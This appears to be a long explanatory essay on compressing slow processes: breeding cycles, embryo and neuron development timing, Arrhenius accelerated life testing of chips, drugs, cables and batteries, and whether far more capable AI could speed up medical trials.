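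In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) shortened the wait for *E. coli* to evolve citrate use from 15 years to weeks or months. They grew the bacteria with citrate as the only food, or with so little other food that citrate users had a large advantage. They obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants, some within 12 generations and others within 100. Lenski's original strain took 63 days in their experiments.

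They conclude that the long wait was an artifact of Lenski's conditions. This seems right for the question of how quickly *E. coli* can evolve to use citrate. But Lenski wanted to know how bacteria evolve when nobody selects for a particular trait, and their experiment can't answer that. Minnich and Hovde (2025) say in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that no other flask in his experiment had produced citrate users after another 20 years.

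### When is a faster generation better than a more accurate choice?

Breeders do push evolution towards a particular result, by choosing which animals or plants become parents. The *breeder's equation* gives the improvement they can expect:

yearly gain = (selection intensity × accuracy × genetic spread) ÷ generation interval

*Selection intensity* is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents exceed the average candidate. Choosing the best 5 percent gives an intensity of about 2. *Accuracy* is the correlation between the breeder's estimate of an animal's genetic merit and its true merit. *Genetic spread* is the standard deviation of true merit. The *generation interval* is the average age of parents when the offspring that replace them are born.

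Suppose that genetic merit for milk has a standard deviation of 600 kilograms a year, and that breeders choose the best 5 percent with an accuracy of 0.9 and a generation interval of six years:

2 × 0.9 × 600 ÷ 6 = 180 kilograms a year

If they choose parents younger, with less information, accuracy might fall to 0.7 and the interval to three years:

2 × 0.7 × 600 ÷ 3 = 280 kilograms a year

Each generation now improves by 840 kilograms instead of 1,080, but generations come twice as often, so progress is 56 percent faster. Halving the interval speeds up progress as long as accuracy stays above 0.45.

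### What did genomic selection do for dairy cattle?

Bulls give no milk, so breeders used to judge a bull by his daughters. He had to mature, and his daughters had to be born, grow up and calve before they gave milk. By then he was four or five years old.

With *genomic selection*, breeders estimate his merit from his DNA soon after birth. They first compare tens of thousands of DNA markers in older animals with milk records, and give each marker a weight. As with an epigenetic clock, adding up the weighted markers gives a prediction for a new animal. Breeders can then use the bull at one year old, as CDCB's *The Effect of Genomics* notes. (CDCB is the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, which runs the American evaluations.)

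The US published its first official genomic evaluations in January 2009. *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals* (García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues, 2016) used the national database to measure their effect in Holsteins, the main American dairy breed. The average age of a bull's father at the bull's birth fell from about seven years to less than two and a half, and the mother's from about four years to nearly two and a half.

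Yearly genetic gain rose by 50 to 100 percent for milk, fat and protein. It rose three- to fourfold for fertility, lifespan and udder health, which depend less on genes and are therefore harder to judge from a few daughters. These traits had barely been improving before, which makes the multiple look larger.

Genomic selection may not account for all of the faster genetic gain in dairy cattle. Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, report that the expected lifetime profit of Holstein bulls' daughters rose by $85 a year from 2011, compared with $40 a year in 2005–2009. But the yearly gain had already tripled by 2005–2009, from $13 in 2000–2004.

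Breeders can lose part of the benefit of shorter generations because each generation may improve less. In Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues' *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (2019), the generation interval of French Holstein bulls halved, but yearly gain rose by only 33 percent. Yearly gain would have doubled if each generation had improved as much as before, so the improvement per generation must have fallen by about a third. It fell by only 10 to 12 percent in two other breeds, Normande and Montbéliarde.

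Genomic selection saved cattle breeders the time they had spent waiting for information, but it didn't make cattle mature faster. The remaining time is mostly what cattle need to mature and reproduce. A bull can't produce semen until it is about a year old and a pregnancy takes nine months, so the interval between generations can't fall much below two years. Cole, in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement*, expects little further reduction without advanced laboratory methods. One proposal is to grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of embryos, so that breeders could produce several generations without raising an animal. Young bulls also produce less semen, of lower quality, so companies already have to keep more of them.

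The markers become less useful as chromosomes reshuffle from one generation to the next. Breeders therefore have to keep recording cows' milk yields and updating the marker weights, even though they no longer wait for a particular bull's daughters to produce milk.

Selecting animals before a trait appears is even harder when the trait comes late in life. *Stochastic simulations to optimize genomic selection for laying hens* models breeding for hens that still lay well at 90 weeks. Cutting the generation interval from 60 weeks to 30 made selection less accurate, because breeders had to rely on records from more distant relatives. Testing the DNA of hens as well as cocks recovered part of the loss.

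Faster breeding also speeds up inbreeding. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* estimates that the share of the genome that North American Holsteins inherited in identical copies from both parents rose from 12 percent in 2011 to 15 percent in 2016. Some of this comes from having more generations. In a simulation of honeybees, *How partial phenotyping to reduce generation intervals can help*, a faster scheme produced 33 percent more generations over 20 years. Inbreeding was 17 to 31 percent higher at the end, although it rose slightly less per generation.

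### How much time can faster flowering save?

Plant breeders have shortened the time crops take to grow. *Speed breeding is a powerful tool to accelerate crop research and breeding* (Watson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) reports up to six generations a year for wheat, barley, chickpeas and peas, compared with two or three in an ordinary glasshouse, and four for canola.

*A roadmap for gene functional characterisation in crops with large genomes* describes how to shorten a wheat generation from at least four months to 8–10 weeks. Lamps give the plants 22 hours of light a day, which makes them flower sooner. Researchers harvest the seeds two to three weeks after flowering, before they are ripe, then dry them and soak them in the cold so that nearly all germinate. Bread wheat usually has three versions of each gene, and researchers can now produce and study a plant with all three disabled in less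 than ten months.

A new variety takes longer because breeders need plants that breed true. After a cross, each round of self-pollination halves the share of genes whose two copies differ. Half of the genes that differed between the parents still have two different copies in the second generation, an eighth in the fourth and less than 1 percent in the eighth.

*Simulations of rate of genetic gain in dry bean breeding programs* assumes that breeders could reach the fourth generation in one year instead of four, then grow one generation a year. This shortens the breeding cycle from eight years to five, so a fourfold speedup in the early generations makes the whole cycle only 1.6 times faster. Breeders still have to test the plants in ordinary fields and seasons. *Genomic interventions for sustainable agriculture* puts the time to develop and release a new crop variety at 10 to 15 years, so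 saving three years would shorten the work by 20 to 30 percent.

Faster flowering saves more time in fruit trees, because apple seedlings often take five years or more to flower and plums take three to seven. Researchers in Germany gave apple trees a flowering gene from silver birch, and the US Department of Agriculture gave plums one from poplar. The modified apples and plums can flower within about a year.

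Shortening generation time is most useful for moving a single trait, such as disease resistance, from a wild apple into one that people want to eat. Breeders cross the wild tree with a good variety, then repeatedly cross the offspring with good varieties until they keep the resistance but little else from the wild tree. At five years per generation, five generations take 25 years.

With the added gene, the first four generations take about four years. Breeders can then keep the gene out of the final variety by choosing seedlings that didn't inherit it, but those seedlings flower at the normal age. The total is about nine years, and growers then need several harvests to judge the fruit.

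### Why do human embryos develop more slowly than mouse embryos?

Human embryos go through much the same steps as mouse embryos but take two to three times as long. This pace is called *developmental tempo*. If researchers understood what sets it, they might be able to grow human tissue as fast as mouse tissue grows.

The best-studied example is the *segmentation clock*, a cycle of gene activity in the cells that form the segments of the spine. These cells make a protein called HES7, which switches off its own gene. As they break the protein down, the gene switches on again. In the embryo, each cycle produces one segment.

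In *A stem cell zoo uncovers intracellular scaling of developmental tempo across mammals* (2023), Lázaro, Costanzo and colleagues grew such cells from the stem cells of four mammals and compared the results with earlier ones from mice and humans.

| Species | One cycle |
|---|---|
| Mouse | 122 minutes |
| Rabbit | 153 minutes |
| Rhinoceros | 236 minutes |
| Cattle | 238 minutes |
| Human | 322 minutes |
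| Marmoset | 388 minutes |

The cycle was longer in species whose cells took longer to break down the HES7 protein and to process the gene's instructions. Body size doesn't explain the pattern, since the slowest cells come from a monkey that weighs less than a rabbit, and neither does the cells' overall metabolic rate. Mouse embryos with the human version of HES7 keep roughly the mouse's pace, so the gene itself doesn't make human cells slow. Something in the cell seems to slow many reactions together, but nobody yet knows what it is.

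Slowing the clock is easier than speeding it up. A poison that blocks cells from using oxygen lengthened the cycle by up to 1.7 times, but the rhythm soon faded. *What does time mean in development?* describes mouse embryos in which geneticists made the clock run faster. The embryos formed more but smaller segments because the clock no longer matched the rate at which the body lengthened. To speed up a whole embryo safely, researchers would have to speed up all of its processes in proportion.

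### Can neurons and organoids mature sooner?

Individual cells don't have to coordinate with a growing body, so they may be easier to speed up. They also have more room for improvement, because human neurons take about ten times as long to mature as mouse neurons. The slow pace seems to come from inside the cell, since human neurons transplanted into a mouse's brain still need about nine months to develop adult features, while transplanted mouse neurons need four weeks.

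Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues (2024), in *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation*, looked for the cause in neurons grown from human stem cells. They made the neurons form at nearly the same time, so that differences in age wouldn't blur the results, and followed them for 100 days. Many genes that control how cells package and mark their DNA became steadily less active as the neurons matured.

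To test whether these genes were holding the neurons back, the researchers disabled, one at a time, 21 genes whose activity had fallen, including 18 of these regulators. For 12 of the 21, the neurons showed stronger calcium signals, a sign of maturity, about two weeks later. Briefly blocking certain epigenetic enzymes also sped up maturation, even when the researchers did it before the neurons had formed. The cells' slow timetable is therefore at least partly set before they become neurons.

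Changing metabolism can also help. In 2023 a Belgian group led by Pierre Vanderhaeghen raised the activity of mitochondria in human neurons, and the cells matured weeks early. The segmentation clock's pace didn't follow metabolic rate across species, but neuron maturation may be controlled differently. *Old enough to be a model?* also points out that cells use products of metabolism to add and remove epigenetic marks, so both methods may partly act on the same brake.

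*Combined small-molecule treatment accelerates maturation of human pluripotent stem cell-derived neurons* describes a drug mixture called GENtoniK. The researchers chose its ingredients by measuring several signs of maturity at once, because a chemical that only made neurons grow longer branches could look effective without making them mature.

These methods could be useful for *organoids*, small pieces of tissue that researchers grow from stem cells to study organs and diseases. A brain organoid can take many months to develop working circuits. If a laboratory needs six months to grow each batch and must see each result before planning the next experiment, it can do about two experiments a year. Halving the growing time would allow up to four.

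A laboratory can sometimes avoid the wait by starting a new batch every month, so that it always has mature organoids on which to test a drug. This doesn't work if the experiment starts with the stem cells, for example to see how a mutation changes development, because each new mutation then requires a new batch that takes six months to mature.

Neurons made to mature faster may not be normal. Ciceri and colleagues blocked EHMT1, among other proteins, and children with only one working copy of the EHMT1 gene have Kleefstra syndrome, which causes intellectual disability. A researcher studying that syndrome could hardly use the same treatment to save time. Even a neuron that matured twice as fast would be far from the state of neurons in an old person's brain, because circuits in the human cortex keep maturing for years after birth.

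### Approving a growth drug before children finish growing

Researchers can't shorten the time children take to grow, but they can measure growth before it is complete. Achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, slows bone growth. Vosoritide, a daily injection from BioMarin, counteracts the signal responsible.

In the main trial, 121 children aged 5 to 17 took vosoritide or a placebo for a year. Those on the drug grew 1.57 centimetres more than those on placebo, who grew about 4 centimetres. In November 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval based on this yearly growth, and required BioMarin to find out the children's final adult height.

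The extra growth would add about 16 centimetres if it continued for ten years, but less than five if it faded after three. The youngest children in the trial were five when they joined, in 2018 at the latest, and will be about 17 in 2030. Using yearly growth as the measure therefore made the drug available to them roughly a decade before anyone could determine its full effect.

Researchers could learn about adult height sooner from children who started vosoritide at 13, but those children have only a few years of growth left, so their results can't show the effect of ten years of treatment. The trial's placebo group can't provide an untreated comparison for adult height because its members could switch to vosoritide after the first year. This was fairer to them, but researchers will have to compare adult heights with records of untreated people instead.

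### Which clocks have moved?

| Clock | Change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Age of Holstein bulls' fathers | 7 years to under 2.5 | Less accurate choices, faster inbreeding |
| Wheat generation | 4 months to 8–10 weeks | Lamps and controlled growing rooms |
| Apple seedling to first flower | 5 years or more to about 1 | An added gene, and one slow generation to remove it |
| Human neurons in culture | Weeks earlier | Cells that may not be normal |
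| Mouse segmentation clock | Faster | Too many segments, and smaller ones |
| Child to adult height | No change | Approval before the full benefit is known |

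## Can decades of material aging be compressed into months?

Researchers can compress decades of material aging into months if they know which process causes the damage and can speed it up without starting a different one. Chip makers reproduce about nine years of use in six weeks this way. Aging is much harder to compress for batteries in storage. A standard forecasting method needs almost five years of data to predict accurately when most of them will wear out.

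In *accelerated life testing*, researchers make a product age faster than it would in normal use, then calculate how long it would normally have lasted. The simplest way is to use it more often. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* gives the example of a washing machine that is normally used six hours a week. A laboratory can test it 28 times faster by running it around the clock. This doesn't help with a server that already runs all day, or with a rubber seal that ages even when it isn't in use. For those, researchers increase the stress on the product, often by heating it.

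Higher stress reduces accumulation time because more units fail during the test. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency, points out that a test in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. Higher stress also reduces lag time, which larger studies can't do. If a seal turns brittle in its twentieth year, a laboratory that makes ten seals age 20 times faster might see this happen within a year.

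### How does heat stand in for time?

Molecules have to get over an energy barrier, the *activation energy*, before they can react. In a hotter material, more of them have enough energy, so the reactions that damage it run faster. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed this explanation in 1889. It gives a formula for the acceleration factor, which here means how many times faster a material ages under test conditions than in normal use:

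acceleration factor = exp[(Ea ÷ k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Ea is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. The temperatures are in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273).

Analog Devices runs chips for 1,000 hours at 125°C to represent ten years at 55°C, according to its *Details of Reliability Calculations*. The difference between 1/T_use and 1/T_test is 0.000536, and dividing by k gives 6.22. The company assumes an activation energy of 0.7 eV, so the exponent is 4.35 and the acceleration factor is about 78. The table shows how much this factor changes with the assumed activation energy.

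| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Normal use represented by 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 eV | 42 | 4.8 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.8 eV | 145 | 16.5 years |

An error of 0.1 eV in the activation energy nearly halves or doubles the predicted life. Activation energies typically range from 0.3 or 0.4 to 1.5 eV, depending on the material and how it fails, so a guess can easily be wrong by more than that. The effect is larger over a wider temperature gap. Between 25°C and 125°C, NIST calculates an acceleration factor of 133 at 0.5 eV and 17,597 at 1.0 eV.

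Engineers can measure the activation energy by testing the material at several temperatures, but they have to wait for failures at the lowest one. A standard for nuclear plant cables requires at least three temperatures, and the cable must last more than 5,000 hours, or about seven months, at the lowest.

Other stresses have their own formulas. High humidity speeds up corrosion. An electric current gradually moves metal atoms along a chip's wiring until the wire breaks, and doubling the current density typically cuts the time to failure to about a quarter. Solder cracks as equipment repeatedly heats and cools, and doubling the temperature swing also cuts the number of cycles it survives to about a quarter. Engineers often multiply the factors for different stresses, which assumes the stresses don't affect each other.

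### What if the test causes a different failure?

All of these calculations are valid only if the higher stress causes the same failures as normal use, but sooner. Boiling an egg, for example, cooks it rather than speeding up the changes it would undergo in a refrigerator.

A hot test can also hide a failure that would occur in normal use. Suppose a process with an activation energy of 0.7 eV makes a part fail after 1,000 hours at 125°C. The formula predicts that the part will last 8.9 years at 55°C. But a second process, with an activation energy of 0.3 eV, would make the part fail after 3,000 hours at 125°C. The test doesn't reveal this second failure because the first process breaks the part sooner. Cooling to 55°C slows the second process by a factor of only 6.5, so the part fails after 2.2 years.

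For this reason, engineers have to calculate a separate factor for each type of failure. They can also check whether lifetimes follow the same pattern at every temperature, since a change in pattern suggests a change in cause. Escobar and Meeker (2007) review many models that engineers have used successfully. In the earlier *Pitfalls of accelerated testing*, however, Meeker and Escobar (1998) warned that predictions of normal life from results at high stress "raise serious concerns".

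### How do drug companies set expiry dates?

Drug regulators accept accelerated tests but also require some real-time data. The ICH published a new draft of its stability guideline in April 2025 (Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH releases overhauled stability guideline for consultation*). Under the draft, a new synthetic drug needs 12 months of data under normal storage and six months under accelerated conditions, from three batches, according to The FDA Group, a consulting firm. Generic drugs need six months of each. According to MasterControl, a software company, normal storage usually means 25°C and 60 percent humidity, and the accelerated test usually means 40°C and 75 percent humidity.

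At 0.7 eV, the extra 15 degrees make a drug age about 3.7 times faster, so six months at the higher temperature represent 22 months, not counting humidity. They would represent 18 months at 0.6 eV and 27 months at 0.8 eV. An error in the activation energy matters much less here than in the chip test because the temperature gap is much smaller.

According to a Qalitex guide for manufacturers, the expiry date can be at most 12 months beyond the period covered by real-time data. A company with one year of data could therefore sell its drug with a two-year shelf life, which saves a year of waiting. The first year needn't delay approval either if the company stores the samples during its phase 3 trial.

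Biological drugs benefit less from the shortcut. Many are large proteins that can unfold when heated but might never do so in a refrigerator. RAPS (2025) reports that the draft requires real-time data for a biological drug's whole proposed shelf life unless the company can justify an alternative. According to RAPS's *Convergence*, companies with limited data on a synthetic drug can use statistical stability models and limited extrapolation.

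### The solar panels that passed their tests

The backsheet of a solar panel is a plastic layer that insulates the wiring from the weather. In the 2010s many manufacturers used a type called AAA, which was cheaper and easier to recycle than older materials. Owen-Bellini, Moffitt and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards validation of combined-accelerated stress testing through failure analysis* that AAA backsheets began to crack after as little as four years outdoors. More than 90 percent failed within seven years, and panels totaling more than 12 gigawatts of capacity contained them. The cracks can cause electric shocks, so owners often had to replace whole panels, and the backsheet's manufacturer went bankrupt.

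Standard accelerated tests had not produced these cracks, which came from a combination of stresses. Ultraviolet light made the plastic easier to break, and tension then pulled it apart. In a computer simulation of the test panels, the tension was by far the greatest at −20°C, because the plastic stiffens and shrinks in the cold, and much lower at 90°C. More heat would therefore have reduced the tension that opened the cracks.

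Owen-Bellini and colleagues put small panels in a chamber that combined ultraviolet light, humidity, water spray, mechanical pressure and temperatures from −20°C to 90°C. One panel had cracked by the end of its 184 days in the chamber, about eight times sooner than the earliest failures outdoors. It showed the same chemical changes as panels from real installations, so the chamber probably hadn't caused an artificial failure.

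The acceleration is modest because the test avoids conditions that couldn't occur in nature. The test is also meant to reveal unknown weaknesses, but a good result on AAA shows only that it can reproduce a failure researchers already knew about. PVEL's *Accelerated Testing Reproducing Backsheet Field Observations* describes another test sequence, which takes about nine months. The sequence reproduced cracks seen in a different backsheet after five years outdoors, but they appeared only after the third round of ultraviolet light, so a laboratory that stopped after two rounds would have passed the material.

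### How do you test a cable for 80 years of use?

Operators of Sweden's nuclear plants aim to run them for up to 80 years, so they need to know how long plastic cable insulation and rubber seals will last. Jacobson and Celina (2026), in *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations*, reviewed the evidence, consulted experts in Europe and the Americas, and found no test that everyone accepts.

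Swedish plants limit the acceleration factor to 250 unless a supplier can justify a higher one. At that limit, 40 years of aging takes 58 days. A 1974 standard allowed tests as short as 100 hours to represent 40 years, which implies a factor of about 3,500.

Such fast aging can be misleading because the surface of hot plastic may use up oxygen before it reaches the inside. The inside then ages less than it would in use at a plant, where oxygen has years to seep in. Plastics can also soften or melt during the test, which changes how they react.

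Experts also disagree about which activation energy to assume when nobody has measured it. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends 0.65 eV, Sweden and Finland use 0.8 eV, and one research group supports 1.0 eV. If a cable lasts 90 days at 120°C, its predicted life at 50°C is about 16, 41 or 147 years, respectively.

Differences between batches add more uncertainty. For one older cable, the prediction was 40 years, plus or minus 26. Jacobson and Celina suggest combining hot tests with other evidence, including the condition of similar materials already in use. Plants that have run for 40 years can provide cables of that age, but no cable that has spent 80 years in a reactor building is available yet.

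### Plutonium, reactor steel and Roman glass

Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium cores, or *pits*, of nuclear weapons, and heat can't speed it up. So American researchers added about 7.5 percent plutonium-238, which decays much faster, to the usual plutonium-239. The mixture aged about 17 times as fast, so three and a half years of aging represented 60 years.

By 2012 the oldest samples from real pits were about 50 years old, and the accelerated samples had reached an equivalent age of 150 years. Researchers saw no serious deterioration in either. *Plutonium Aging* (2026), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reports that some effects of aging started to appear after 2010 in both natural and accelerated samples. JASON concludes that the plutonium seems to be aging slowly and that the changes don't cast doubt on the weapons' present performance.

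In 2006, JASON estimated that most types of plutonium pit would last at least 100 years (Liang 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*). Twenty more years of real aging have been consistent with that estimate but can't confirm it.

The accelerated samples may not match natural ones exactly, because plutonium partly repairs radiation damage as its atoms move back into place, and adding plutonium-238 speeds up the damage much more than the repair. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes an ultrasound method that avoids this problem because it can detect the aging of plutonium-239 within hours, without acceleration. Researchers still have to extrapolate from hours to decades.

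Nuclear plants use a similar method for steel. Neutrons from the reactor core gradually make the surrounding steel vessel brittle, so operators place samples of the same steel closer to the core, where more neutrons hit them. If a sample receives neutrons three times as fast as the vessel wall, 10 years in the reactor can show roughly what the wall will be like after 30. Operators avoid very high exposure rates because the same number of neutrons may do different damage if they arrive much faster.

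Nuclear waste has to stay isolated for far longer than any laboratory can test. Several countries melt their most radioactive waste into glass, which then has to resist groundwater for many thousands of years. Researchers can check their models of how glass corrodes against ancient glass, including Roman glass that has spent about 1,800 years in seawater. Like the stored blood samples from old trials, this glass has already aged, so researchers don't have to wait. But Roman glass has a different composition and contains no radioactive waste. Archaeologists also find only the pieces that survived, which may make glass look more durable than it is.

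### Why is battery aging in storage hard to speed up?

Lithium-ion batteries lose capacity even when they aren't being used. This matters for electric cars, which are parked about 90 percent of the time. *A decade of insights* (Lam, Cui and colleagues, 2025) presents data on 232 commercial cells of eight types, stored at 24°C to 85°C for up to 13 years.

Based on one Panasonic cell's aging at 45°C and 60°C, the Arrhenius formula predicted that the cell would lose 10 percent of its capacity after 128 weeks at 24°C, but it actually took 231 weeks. The formula worked better for some other cells. Even cells with similar chemistry from the same company responded differently to heat, so a measurement of how much heat speeds up aging in one cell may be wrong for another.

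This is likely because several reactions age a battery at once, and heat speeds them up by different amounts. Predictions can work over a shorter range. *Theory of SEI Formation in Rechargeable Batteries* (2012) successfully predicted 14.5 months of aging at 15°C from six months of data at 30–60°C.

Researchers can also leave a battery at room temperature and extrapolate from its first years. They usually assume that the capacity lost after time t follows a power law:

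capacity loss = a × tᵇ

Much of the loss comes from a layer that grows on one of the electrodes. The layer slows its own growth as it thickens, so in theory b should be 0.5. With b at 0.5, a cell that loses 5 percent in its first year would reach 10 percent four years after it was new. With b at 0.7 it would take 2.7 years, and with b at 1 it would take two.

Lam and colleagues found that b varied widely between cells. To predict to within half a year when 90 percent of the cells at 24°C would reach the 10 percent loss, they needed almost five years of data, which was 90 percent of the time until that point. For one cell, early forecasts were more than two years too short, and later ones were four years too long. They argue that short tests need better models to be useful, and that researchers will have to check those models against long-term data.

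### Can a battery's first cycles predict its life?

Charging and discharging also wear out batteries. Laboratories can speed up this wear by cycling cells without a break, but running them to the end of their life can still take months or years. In 2019 Severson and colleagues used machine learning to predict how many cycles a battery would last from data collected before its capacity had noticeably fallen. Such predictions let researchers stop a test sooner, although they don't make the battery age faster.

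More recent work tries to make predictions for batteries unlike those the model was trained on. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on public data from small cylindrical cells, then tested it on 123 large flat cells of eight types. The model used the first 50 cycles to estimate physical properties such as how easily lithium moves through the electrodes. It needed measurements from those cycles for only about half of the cells, and made predictions for the rest from how they would be charged and discharged.

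The predicted average lifetimes had a mean error of 7.2 percent for groups of similar cells that lasted between about 250 and 1,700 cycles. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the method would cut the evaluation from 1,333 days to 33. The company behind the cells had already tested them over five years of development, so this saving is calculated and has not been achieved in practice.

*Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025; final version September 2026) reports a higher error on a larger dataset of 977 batteries aged under 532 conditions. Its general model uses up to 100 early cycles and has an average error of 15.1 percent, or about 150 cycles for a battery that lasts 1,000. Further training on each set of batteries reduced the error across 12 sets to 13.7 percent. The two studies used different batteries, so their errors don't show that Zhang's method is twice as accurate.

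The general model made large errors on sodium-ion, zinc-ion and large industrial lithium-ion cells until the researchers gave it examples of each. A company with a new kind of battery may therefore still have to run some cells to the end of their lives before it can save time on the others. The researchers had only one battery for more than 400 of the 532 conditions.

An error of 15 percent may be small enough to rule out the worst of a hundred designs, but a manufacturer would want more certainty before offering a ten-year warranty. These tests also measure life in cycles, but a car battery that seldom goes through a full cycle may lose much of its capacity while parked.

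### Why can't medicine use the same methods?

Engineers can heat a hundred cables until they fail and then cut them open to find out why, but doctors can't deliberately harm patients to see how they will age. The human body also tolerates very little extra stress. A fever of 2°C would speed up a chemical reaction with an activation energy of 0.7 eV by only 18 percent.

Giving animals much higher doses of a drug than people would take is a form of overstress. It has the same weakness as testing a material at too high a temperature, because a large dose can cause harm that a normal one never would. In people, enrolling participants at high risk of the outcome can shorten a trial, but it doesn't make anyone's disease progress faster.

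Surrogate endpoints are the closest medical counterpart to predicting a battery's life from its first cycles, since both rely on earlier cases followed to the end. But a company can keep running a few batteries to check the prediction without harming anyone. If a surrogate is wrong, patients may take a useless or harmful drug for years before researchers find out.

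## How much would far more capable AI speed up medicine?

Far more capable AI could make medical research several times faster for diseases that respond to treatment within weeks, but it would help much less with diseases that change over years. Suppose a new treatment needs four rounds of human trials, each building on the last. If each round took six months, as it might for some blood cancers, all four would take two years. If each round had to run until enough people had died to show that a drug slows aging, all four would take about 24 years, even with 100,000 people in each trial.

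### A century of progress in ten years

In the best-known forecast, the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects powerful AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Those five to ten years begin once there are millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and can direct laboratory robots or human staff.

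Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most progress in biology. A small number of researchers make them, often more than once, which suggests that talent matters more than luck. Researchers could also have made many of them sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once and make them at least ten times as often.

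He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because experiments take time and researchers must repeat them to learn what they can't deduce. For drugs, he assumes about a year from start to finish and "a few tries". In a 2026 interview that Teslo quotes, he again suggested that trials might take one year.

CRISPR also shows that faster discovery doesn't by itself shorten development. The first CRISPR treatment was approved in 2023, eleven years after researchers turned the system into an editing tool. If they had done that in 2002, patients might have had the treatment a decade sooner, but developing it would still have taken eleven years. A one-year limit would also conflict with present safety guidelines for long-term drugs, under which at least 100 patients take the drug for a year, because researchers have to recruit those patients first.

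### Would better drugs make trials faster?

Teslo objects that Amodei confuses how likely a trial is to succeed with how long it takes. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds. The table shows what would change if AI raised that share, assuming each attempt takes two years.

| Chance that each drug works | Drugs to test at once for a 90% chance of a success | Average attempts, one after another | Average wait, one after another |
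|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 10 | 20 years |
| 25% | 9 | 4 | 8 years |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 4 years |
| 80% | 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 years |

Testing four good drug candidates at once takes two years, the same as testing 22 weak ones, but it costs much less and gives fewer patients drugs that don't work. Higher success rates save time when attempts have to follow one another, either because each new design depends on why the last one failed or because a rare disease has only enough patients for one trial at a time.

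Amodei also expects AI to find treatments with much larger effects, and Teslo's distinction doesn't rebut that argument. A drug can be very likely to work and still have a small effect, so making drugs more likely to work would do little to shorten trials. Larger effects could shorten them, as the earlier calculation showed, until lag time becomes the main limit.

Teslo also distinguishes large trials that confirm a benefit from small early trials in which researchers learn how a drug behaves in people. Most AI models for drug development are trained on data from cells and animals. They would need far more human data to predict results in people with near certainty, and that data has to come from trials running at their present speed. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that Teslo therefore wants more and faster early trials, while Amodei wants regulators to be less sceptical of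 treatments that work unusually well. Both want better surrogate endpoints.

If AI improves drugs while slow trials stay slow, Teslo expects investors to favour diseases whose trials reach their endpoints quickly, such as cancer. Research on aging could then fall further behind other fields even as AI makes every field more productive.

### How many rounds does a new treatment need?

The forecasts are easier to compare with a simple calculation:

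development time = number of successive rounds × time per round

Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, says AI has cut the rounds of designing, making and testing a new molecule from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan, *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). This laboratory work would therefore take 12 weeks instead of about 64. Fewer rounds make the work about 2.7 times faster, and shorter rounds double that speed.

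Rounds in patients take longer. Teslo, in *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, describes how researchers developed CAR-T, the altered immune cells that attack blood cancers.

The first trials, in the mid-2000s, were disappointing because the altered cells recognised and killed cancer cells but soon disappeared from the blood. Researchers concluded that the cells were receiving one activation signal when they needed two. Carl June's group at the University of Pennsylvania added a component that supplied the second signal and published its first results in 2011. The cells multiplied more than a thousandfold in patients and lasted for months. In 2013 the group reported that the treatment also worked in two children with a faster-growing leukaemia. In a later, larger trial, 82 percent of treated patients went into complete remission, and the FDA approved the therapy in 2017.

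Teslo refers to nearly two decades of clinical studies, but the four rounds with dates span about 12 years, or three years each. Biology accounts for only a small part of that. The cells peaked about 28 days after the infusion, and even six months of follow-up in every round would have taken only two years in total. The other ten years presumably went to understanding the failures, redesigning and making the cells, raising money and getting permission. Teslo notes that researchers often have to make the cells for these small studies in facilities that meet the standards for mass-produced drugs, which can cost millions of dollars.

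Immunologists already knew that these cells need a second signal, so a better reasoner might have included it from the start, removing one of the four rounds and cutting the 12 years to about nine. But June's group had not expected such a low dose to work, and nobody could have been confident that the cells would persist before seeing them do so in a patient. Shortening every round to six months would have saved more time, cutting the total to two years.

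The same calculation gives very different results for other diseases. The figures below use the trial lengths estimated in earlier sections and leave out any time between rounds, so they are optimistic.

| Trial | Time per round | Four rounds | Rounds completed in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAR-T, as it happened | 3 years | 12 years | 3 |
| CAR-T, observation only | 6 months | 2 years | 20 |
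| Amodei's one-year trial | 1 year | 4 years | 10 |
| Alzheimer's drug like lecanemab, with 4,000 people treated for one year instead of 18 months and recruitment ten times faster | Just over 17 months | 6 years | 6 |
| Osteoporosis drug, measured by bone density | 2.5 years | 10 years | 4 |
| Drug that slows aging by a fifth, measured by deaths among 100,000 people | 6 years | 24 years | 1 |

If trials take a year and a treatment needs three tries, Amodei's forecast is arithmetically possible, because three years fit into a decade. This could well be true for some cancers and infections. But at today's median of about eight years from first human trial to approval, three successive attempts would take about 24 years.

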